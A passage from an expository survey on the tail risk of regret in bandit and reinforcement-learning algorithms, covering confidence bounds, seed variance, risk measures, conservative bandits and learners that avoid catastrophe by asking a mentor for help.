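to the regret. The remainder depends on luck in which states the episodes reach, a source of risk that bandits do not have. Suppose one patient in a thousand develops a complication, and the current policy would treat it wrongly at a cost of 0.5. Every episode adds 0.0005 to the regret, but the algorithm gets evidence of its mistake only when the complication occurs. With a chance of 0.7 per cent, it does not occur among the first 5,000 patients, and the regret has by then grown by 2.5 without teaching the algorithm anything.

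Khodadadian and Moharrami bound this kind of luck with the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded, unpredictable changes can drift. For x above H + R₀, the result is

P(R ≥ x) ≤ exp(−3(x − H − R₀)² / (4H(H+1)(2H+1)N)) + SMHN exp(−2μN^α).

The first term falls like the tail of a normal distribution. It dominates until x reaches roughly H^(3/2) N^((1+α)/2). Beyond that point the second term dominates, and the bound no longer falls as x grows.

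An anytime version uses (k+1)^α instead of N^α in the bonus, where k is the number of completed episodes. Its tail bound for large losses is about exp(−(x/H)^α), which depends on x instead of N. The proof counts an initial number of episodes proportional to x/H as lost, because the bonus is still small then.

### What the tuning parameter buys

Expected regret is at most of order H³SM(S + N^α)/Δ, so a higher α raises average regret in exchange for a lower risk of large regret. The table shows this trade-off for a million episodes. As before, E is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, and the figures ignore constants, logarithmic factors and the number of steps H.

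| α | Expected regret | E for a loss of 10,000, N known | Same, N unknown | E for a loss of 100,000, N known | Same, N unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32 | 32 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 3/4 | 31,623 | no bound | no bound | 10,000 | 5,623 |

Khodadadian and Moharrami prove only upper bounds on the tail. The two-step problem limits how much such bounds can be improved, because no bandit algorithm with expected regret of order N^α in every fixed environment can have E above order N^α, or x^α if it does not know N. The row for α = 1/4 equals those limits, so the second part of the tail bound has the best possible powers of N and x.

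The first part may be improvable. With N known and α = 1/2, the bandit limit for a loss of 10,000 is 1,000, while the bound gives only 100. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality allows for the largest possible noise in every episode, but the noise is zero whenever the algorithm follows a fully optimal policy, and it is always zero in the two-step problem.

The method fails at α = 0 because the bound on the failure probability no longer shrinks as N grows. Replacing μN^α with c ln N, for a constant c, fixes this and gives the usual kind of logarithmic bonus. The bound is then SMH × N^(1−2c), a power law, as the derivation for two-step problems requires.

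### Where the bounds say little

The theorem's constants are very large. In the drug problem with a million patients, α = 1/4 and μ = 1, the chance that the good event fails is at most about 4 in 10²¹. But R₀ is about 2 million and regret cannot exceed 100,000, so the bound is uninformative for this trial. It becomes useful only after about 53 million patients. Balancing the bonuses suggests that the algorithm does much better than the bound, giving drug B to about 2,900 patients for a regret of about 290, compared with 68 for KL-UCB.

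The algorithm also needs a table entry for every state, action and step, which restricts it to problems with few states. R₀ grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap anywhere, so two nearly equal treatments for one rare condition can make the whole bound useless. The bound also requires Δ to be positive. The algorithm itself handles small gaps poorly because its bonus lacks the 1/n part of the two-part bandit bonus, so it is not worst-case optimal for α above 0.

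Khodadadian and Moharrami have a second theorem for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value instead of estimating transition probabilities. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the observed reward, plus the value of the next state, plus a bonus. The bonus is

4H^(3/2) × √((ln(2SMHN) + μN^α) / n),

and the tail again has two parts, with a second term of exp(−μN^α). The theorem covers only the version that knows N. The counterpart of R₀ is proportional to H⁶ instead of H³, and in the drug problem it comes to about 1.6 billion.

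### Guarantees that hold for every accuracy at once

Most earlier guarantees for these problems hold with probability 1 − δ for a δ chosen in advance. *Tiered Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that several algorithms whose regret depends on the gaps take δ as an input and keep it fixed. With probability 1 − δ, their regret after k episodes is at most C₁ + C₂ ln(k/δ). If the remaining runs lose a fixed amount per episode, they add about δN to the expected regret after N episodes, which is no longer negligible once N exceeds 1/δ.

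Setting δ to exp(−2μN^α) in an ordinary confidence width of order √(ln(1/δ)/n) produces a bonus like the one Khodadadian and Moharrami use. They add an analysis of the entire regret tail for this choice of δ.

Dann and colleagues proposed a stronger guarantee with a fixed δ, called Uniform-PAC. They call an episode an ε-mistake if its policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. A traditional PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits the number of ε-mistakes for one chosen ε, with probability 1 − δ. An algorithm can satisfy it and still fall short of the best policy by ε/2 in every episode. Under Uniform-PAC, with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit must hold for all ε simultaneously, and it may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and ln(1/δ).

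On that event, the algorithm's policies converge to the best possible reward, and regret is small for every N. When N is large, UBEV's regret on the same event is of order H²√(SMN), up to logarithmic factors. A regret bound alone does not imply convergence. In medical treatment, for example, it also cannot distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects that add up to the same regret.

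Uniform-PAC does not cover the remaining δ share of runs, in which the loss can last forever. UBEV's confidence width for an action is of order √((ln ln n + ln(SMH/δ))/n), which depends on the number of tries n but does not grow while the action goes untried. UCBVI's width contains ln N, so it keeps retrying every action as N grows. Dann and colleagues present this retrying as a flaw, and UBEV learned faster in their simulations. In bandits, however, UCB recovers from a bad start by retrying actions.

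They proved that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound at a small enough ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than N in every two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1. For example, suppose drug A cures 60 per cent of patients and drug B 50 per cent, and the algorithm gives B to at most F patients with probability 1 − δ, however long the trial. If B actually cures 70 per cent, the algorithm still gives it to at most F patients with probability at least (1 − δ) × 0.6^F, and nearly everyone in those runs gets the worse drug. This lower bound on the probability is extremely small when F is in the hundreds, but it does not depend on N.

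In some environments, a Uniform-PAC algorithm with a fixed δ has a heavier regret tail than UCB, because its probability of regret proportional to the length of the run does not approach zero as the run gets longer. This matters less for a trial of known length, because δ can be set to one billionth, and this increases the bound only by a factor that grows with ln(1/δ).

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a Uniform-PAC algorithm may still choose a very bad policy late in the run. Their guarantee bounds the loss in each round t by a quantity that shrinks with t, at best about as fast as 1/√t. Successive elimination satisfies it for bandits, as does an algorithm they construct for episodic problems. UCB-style optimistic algorithms cannot reach the best rate because they occasionally return to poor arms.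 This guarantee also holds only with probability 1 − δ, and it implies Uniform-PAC, so it too rules out slowly growing expected regret in every environment.

### Differences between training runs

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tables with neural networks, which none of these theorems cover. Researchers have instead measured how much the results differ when they train the same system several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices.

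The spread across seeds does not test the theorem on heavy-tailed regret. The theorem applies to algorithms with very low expected regret. It describes how fast the probability of losing a great deal of reward during learning falls as runs get longer. Seed studies mostly compare how good policies are after a fixed amount of training, using algorithms with no guarantee of such low regret. They also include too few runs to detect rare failures. If none of 100 runs fails, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 3 per cent, and if none of three runs fails, it is 63 per cent.

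Early studies showed large differences between training runs that differ only in their random seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten such runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task. Splitting the runs into two groups of five produced average learning curves that differed significantly.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring the tail by the average final performance of the worst runs. The experiments used 30 runs per task for simulated robots but only five per game for Atari, so the worst tenth of Atari runs is less than one run. Two of the robot-control algorithms, SAC and TD3, had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training.

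More recent measurements show that results across runs often do not follow a bell curve. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs of each algorithm per task. In its examples, the results were roughly normal for some tasks, skewed for others, and split into two groups for still others. In a goal-reaching task in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), success rates ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds, with the variation spread over all the runs rather than coming from a few outliers.

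*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks to find out how many seeds are enough. The average width of its confidence intervals fell from about 90 per cent with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. The paper also warns that a few seeds can give similar results by chance, which makes the variance look too small.

Even after training ends, a single policy's results can have a tail across episodes, which is separate from the tail of regret during learning. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), one trained policy for a simulated running robot exceeded ten times its cost budget in 85 of 200 episodes.

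For reinforcement learning of language models, the published spreads are mostly smaller, but they come from very few runs. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the average benchmark scores of three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, used three seeds per setting and reports a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. If the results are normally distributed, a standard deviation measured from three runs is compatible with a true value between half and six times the measured one.

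Other systems vary more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation, confirming a 2-point improvement takes about 99 runs of each method. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the effect under study, so a single run could have suggested either a positive or a negative effect.

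A standard deviation also hides a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail, where the failed runs most resemble a bandit run stuck on the wrong arm. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes repeated training of a model that clicks and types on a screen. On the hardest setting, about 40 per cent of runs ended with a score near 0.09 and 60 per cent with a score near 0.80. The evidence for two separate groups is modest, with ten runs and a p-value of 0.07. If the split is real, an experiment with three runs would miss the failures about 22 per cent of the time, because all three runs would land in the better group.

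## Is expected regret the right guarantee when disaster must be avoided?

A certain loss of 100 cures has the same expected regret as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000. Whether it is reasonable to consider them equally bad depends on how a large loss affects the people who bear it and whether the algorithm can make up for a mistake later.

### The case against the average

Expected regret can be the right measure even for a learner that runs only once. Critics usually start from the fact that many learners do run only once, as in the drug trial, where no good runs elsewhere can make up for a bad one. But Lattimore and Szepesvári cite the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which covers single choices as well as repeated ones. Under certain axioms of rational behaviour, a decision maker must choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility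 measures how good each outcome is. Minimizing expected regret is therefore right for a single drug trial if the 100,000th lost cure is as bad as the first.

The case therefore rests on a second premise, that harm grows faster than the size of the loss. This is often true of money. A firm that can survive losing a tenth of its revenue will probably not survive losing nine tenths, and an investor who loses half of a fund must double what is left to recover. Fan and Glynn represent this risk aversion by minimizing the average of R(T)^p for some p above 1. A heavy tail can make this average very large.

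Even then, the benefit of more exploration does not always outweigh the regret it adds. The table gives the average squared regret (p = 2) of UCB with a gap of 0.5 and normal rewards of variance 1. The average combines typical runs, modeled with a bell curve, and runs ruined by a single very low first reward.

| Steps | Usual exploration | Twice the exploration |
|---|---|---|
| A million | about 4,600 | about 13,000 |
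| A billion | about 500,000 | about 29,000 |

Extra exploration isn't worthwhile over a million steps, because disasters are so rare that the regret it adds to ordinary runs outweighs them, even when losses are squared. It is clearly worthwhile over a billion steps.

The third premise is that the mean hides rare runs. The mean does include them, weighted by their probability. But if a user considers a loss twice as large to be more than twice as bad, expected regret alone is not enough to calculate their expected utility. A simulation of ordinary size will also probably contain no disastrous runs. This is a good reason to report the tail of the regret distribution alongside the mean, whichever algorithm one prefers.

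### A million runs of 10,000 steps

Expected regret is easiest to defend when there are many independent runs and their losses simply add up. Suppose a website runs a separate bandit algorithm on each of a million pages for 10,000 steps, with a gap of 0.5. By the 1/T rule, about 100 of these runs are disastrous, and each loses at most 5,000, for a total of at most 500,000. Ordinary regret is about 37 per run, or 37 million in total, so the disasters account for little more than 1 per cent of the loss. Doubling the exploration would remove nearly all of them but would add another 37 million in regret, so an owner who cares only about the total should accept the disasters.

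The figure of 100 is very rough and can be far too high or too low, because the 1/T rule omits constants and all factors that change more slowly than a power of T. For normal rewards with variance 1, a bad first reward keeps UCB away from the best arm for all 10,000 steps in about 0.8 runs per million. Including longer bad starts raises the expected number of lost runs to roughly one per million. If the true variance is twice what the algorithm assumes, a bad first reward alone causes about 350 lost runs per million.

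The 350 runs also point to a weakness in the argument from many runs. Averaging over many runs evens out bad luck, which is independent from run to run, but it does not correct a wrong assumption about the noise, because every copy of the algorithm shares it.

Defenders of expected regret can also point out that a one-in-T chance of failure may be negligible compared with other risks. By the earlier rough estimate, KL-UCB fails in about one in 85 million two-drug trials. If mislabeling ruins one trial in 10,000, a better exploration bonus barely changes the overall failure rate. But the estimate for KL-UCB assumes that patients' results are independent, and the risk is higher if they are not.

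### What other guarantees offer

| Guarantee | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| High-probability bound | Regret in a share 1 − δ of runs | Any loss in the remaining runs |
| Bound on the whole tail | The chance of a loss of each size | Higher regret in ordinary runs |
| Risk measure applied to regret | For example, average regret in the worst 1 per cent of runs | Much larger losses in still rarer runs |
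| Floor on performance | How far total reward falls below that of a known default | Never finding anything better than the default |

A high-probability bound suits a user who can choose an acceptable failure rate in advance and does not mind how bad the failures are. A bound on the whole tail requires no such choice, but an algorithm must give up consistency to have light-tailed regret.

Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that regret defined as an expectation is useless for measuring risk, because taking the expectation removes the randomness. A risk measure must be applied to the regret of individual runs. They also advise against using variance, because it penalizes unusually good runs as well as bad ones and does not capture the skew of regret.

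Conditional value-at-risk, the average regret over a fixed share of the worst runs, avoids both problems. For the two invented drug-trial algorithms with equal expected regret, the average over the worst 5 per cent of runs is 100 for the steady algorithm and about 1,810 for the one with rare disasters. Value-at-risk, the lowest level that regret exceeds in at most 5 per cent of runs, is 100 for the steady algorithm and 10 for the other, so it ranks the dangerous algorithm as better.

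A bound on conditional value-at-risk at a fixed level, such as the average regret in the worst 1 per cent of runs, cannot rule out a heavy tail. Regret is never negative, so this average is at most 100 times the expected regret. Any algorithm with logarithmic expected regret therefore also has logarithmic conditional value-at-risk, with a constant up to 100 times larger. To detect disasters that occur with probability 1/T, the share of runs would have to shrink as T grows, which amounts to studying the tail itself.

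Most work on risk-averse bandits applies the risk measure to each arm's rewards rather than to the algorithm's regret. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) gives the example of driving to an important meeting, where a slightly slower route with a more predictable travel time may be better. *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives* (2018) analyses many such criteria together. But an algorithm looking for the most predictable route can still settle on the wrong one after a bad start.

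### A floor throughout the run

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to improve its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its current revenue at any time. The current website is a default arm with mean reward μ₀. At every step t, the total of the mean rewards of the arms pulled so far must be at least

(1 − α) μ₀ t,

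where α is 0.1 for this company. The amount by which the total exceeds this floor is the budget. Each pull of the default arm adds αμ₀ to it.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows:

1. Find the arm that UCB would pull.
2. Using the lower end of each arm's confidence interval, calculate what the budget would be after that pull.
3. If the result is not negative, pull the arm. Otherwise pull the default.

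Suppose the default arm gives an average reward of 0.5, and each pull of it adds 0.05 to the budget. A new arm might give no reward, so trying it uses up 0.45. The algorithm can therefore explore only once in ten steps at first. As it learns that some arms are nearly as good as the default or better, it can explore more freely.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the floor holds at every step and regret is of order

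√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where n is the horizon, K is the number of arms besides the default, and L grows logarithmically with n and 1/δ. The second term is the price of the floor. A simpler method, which builds up a large budget before exploring at all, multiplies the first term by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in this example. Wu and colleagues also prove that a price of order K/(αμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the floor has to hold only at the end of the run.

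In the paper's experiment, the default arm had a mean reward of 0.5, one arm was better at 0.6, and three were worse at 0.4. With α = 0.1, the algorithm's average regret per step eventually came close to UCB's. The theoretical bound is much weaker. For these arms and 10,000 steps, it exceeds 20,000 with the simpler of the paper's two confidence widths, although regret cannot exceed 2,000.

A floor only prevents the algorithm from doing much worse than the company already does, which may be what matters to a company that needs cash to keep operating. It does not prevent regret proportional to T. In this example, a run that stays with the default forever adds 0.1 to its regret at every step without breaking the rule.

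Later work changes what the floor applies to. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) requires the floor to hold for the reward actually received in each run, and assumes a default with a known, constant reward. A floor is harder to enforce in problems with states. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that switching back to the default policy may not rebuild the budget immediately, because the learner may already have reached a poor state. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is stricter and requires every action to have a mean reward of at least 1 − α times the default's, so the learner cannot use reward from earlier rounds to offset a bad action.

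### When one trial can be fatal

Every remedy for heavy tails in the earlier sections adds exploration. This helps if the disaster is a long series of mediocre choices, but it is harmful if a single pull can end the run.

Suppose each pull of the worse arm has a hidden one in a thousand chance of causing irreparable harm. The table uses a gap of 0.5 between the arms' mean rewards, normal rewards with variance 1, and 10,000 steps. Its figures don't account for harm ending the run early.

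| Policy | Pulls of the worse arm | Chance of irreparable harm |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 74 | 7% |
| UCB with twice the exploration | 147 | 14% |
| UCB with the 1/n bonus, η = 4 | 1,214 | 70% |

The policy with the lightest regret tail is by far the most dangerous here. A budget does not help either, because past revenue cannot make up for a death.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result. Their learner may face any environment a computer program could simulate, including ones with inescapable traps. The learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still attainable from its present situation. This requirement is weak enough that a learner caught in a trap satisfies it, because no better reward is attainable there.

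They assume that the true environment never offers almost perfect rewards forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the learner. If the event is the learner's destruction, it is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. The main steps of the proof are:

1. Suppose the learner tries some course of action only a finite number of times, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
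2. Some other environment matches everything the learner has seen, but there one more try would bring perfect rewards forever.
3. A learner that never tries again would fall short in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore keep trying.
4. If each try has at least a chance ε of destroying the learner, it survives k tries with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, which tends to zero.

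With ε = 0.01, for example, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 per cent. The argument resembles the proof that a consistent bandit algorithm must keep pulling an arm that looks worse, because it might be better. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and deciding not to try.

One possible reply is that the theorem describes an infinite future and does not specify when the destruction would happen. Another is that "incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases, since a chess program that cannot destroy itself counts as incapacitated but has lost nothing. Cohen and colleagues answer that an advanced agent acting in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before destruction became impossible.

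A more fundamental reply is to give up asymptotic optimality. The learner has to keep jumping only because its guarantee covers environments in which the next jump leads to paradise. A Bayesian learner that assigns this a low probability can stop. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until an unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, while never trying it is worth 0.5. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the learner should not try again. Rothschild's seller stopped experimenting for a similar reason. This incomplete learning is a defect in a pricing problem, but it may keep the learner alive in a dangerous environment.

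### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a learner called Mentee, which leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. The probability that it defers to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn by deferring. They prove that this probability tends to zero and that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. These results don't fully guarantee safety, because Mentee can still enter a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

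Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps. Entering a trap gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

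*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each step's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The learner tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of survival. Low average regret is not nearly enough to make survival likely. A total regret of 10 over 10,000 steps would be excellent for a bandit algorithm, but a catastrophe risk of 0.001 at each step leaves a survival chance of about 1 in 22,000. The paper therefore requires total regret, measured against the mentor the learner can ask for help, to shrink to zero as the horizon grows.

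Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks a mentor for help in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section doesn't help in the others. With a million steps and 10,000 sections, a learner that guesses in every section has about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though each wrong guess adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. Asking for help in a few sections hardly changes that chance.

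The positive result requires two more assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn when there is no danger. The problem must also allow "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the right action there. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction if the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. Because the policy class is learnable, the algorithm makes few mistakes, and the similarity requirement keeps the risk from each one small.

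Their paper left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in a problem with irreversible states and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, both permanent. No learner can choose well between them without outside information. They criticize asymptotic optimality because a learner in hell satisfies it. Their definition of regret compares the learner's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a learner that goes to hell accumulates regret over almost the whole run.

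The proof builds on the earlier guarantee. An irreparable mistake loses at most the reward from the remaining steps, so expected regret is at most about T times the total risk of such mistakes. If that risk tends to zero, regret grows more slowly than T. According to Plaut and colleagues, two 2019 results, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, also used outside help in problems with irreversible states. Both assumed finitely many states, so a learner with enough time could ask about every one.

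The bounds improve slowly with the number of steps, T. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the bound on the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bounds for a million steps are about 32,000 questions and a 3 per cent extra risk with n = 1, and about 530,000 questions and a 53 per cent extra risk with n = 10. The learner may need fewer questions and face less risk than this. The chance that an optimized bandit algorithm loses a whole run falls much faster, roughly as 1/T, but avoiding irreparable harm is a much harder problem than making a bandit algorithm's tail lighter.

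Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and recognizing unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem. The mentor must also be available at every step. Since the guarantee is relative to the mentor, it offers little safety if the mentor is careless.

### Clinical trials, prices and AI agents

Simchi-Levi and colleagues list digital clinical trials among the applications of bandit algorithms, and healthcare, finance and supply chains among the fields where tail risk matters. Both kinds of disaster can occur in a clinical trial. Light-tailed policies prevent the trial from giving most patients the less effective drug, but they would expose more patients to a drug that occasionally kills.

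The theorems also describe algorithms that nobody supervises. In the trial of two drugs, KL-UCB abandons drug A after 20 failures in a row, a run that would be normal if the drug never worked. Doctors who knew from earlier studies that the drug helps a fair share of patients would recognize the failures as bad luck and could order more tests. An algorithm given the same knowledge would be less likely to abandon the drug by mistake.

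The conservative approach of Wu and colleagues suits pricing and website design when a firm already has a default that works. A firm that sets thousands of prices separately is closer to the case of many independent runs, so expected regret may be a good guarantee for it unless a temporary loss could exhaust its cash.

The work on irreversible harm is the most directly linked to AI agents. Plaut and colleagues argue that even an agent trained where all errors are recoverable will meet new situations once deployed. They suggest that a human doctor could oversee AI surgeons and that a backup driver could take over from a self-driving car. Both depend on the agent recognizing unfamiliar situations early enough for the human to act. Khodadadian and Moharrami cite robots that work near people as an application for bounds on the whole regret tail. But they assume that every episode starts from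 the same state, so their bounds do not cover a robot that injures someone or destroys itself.
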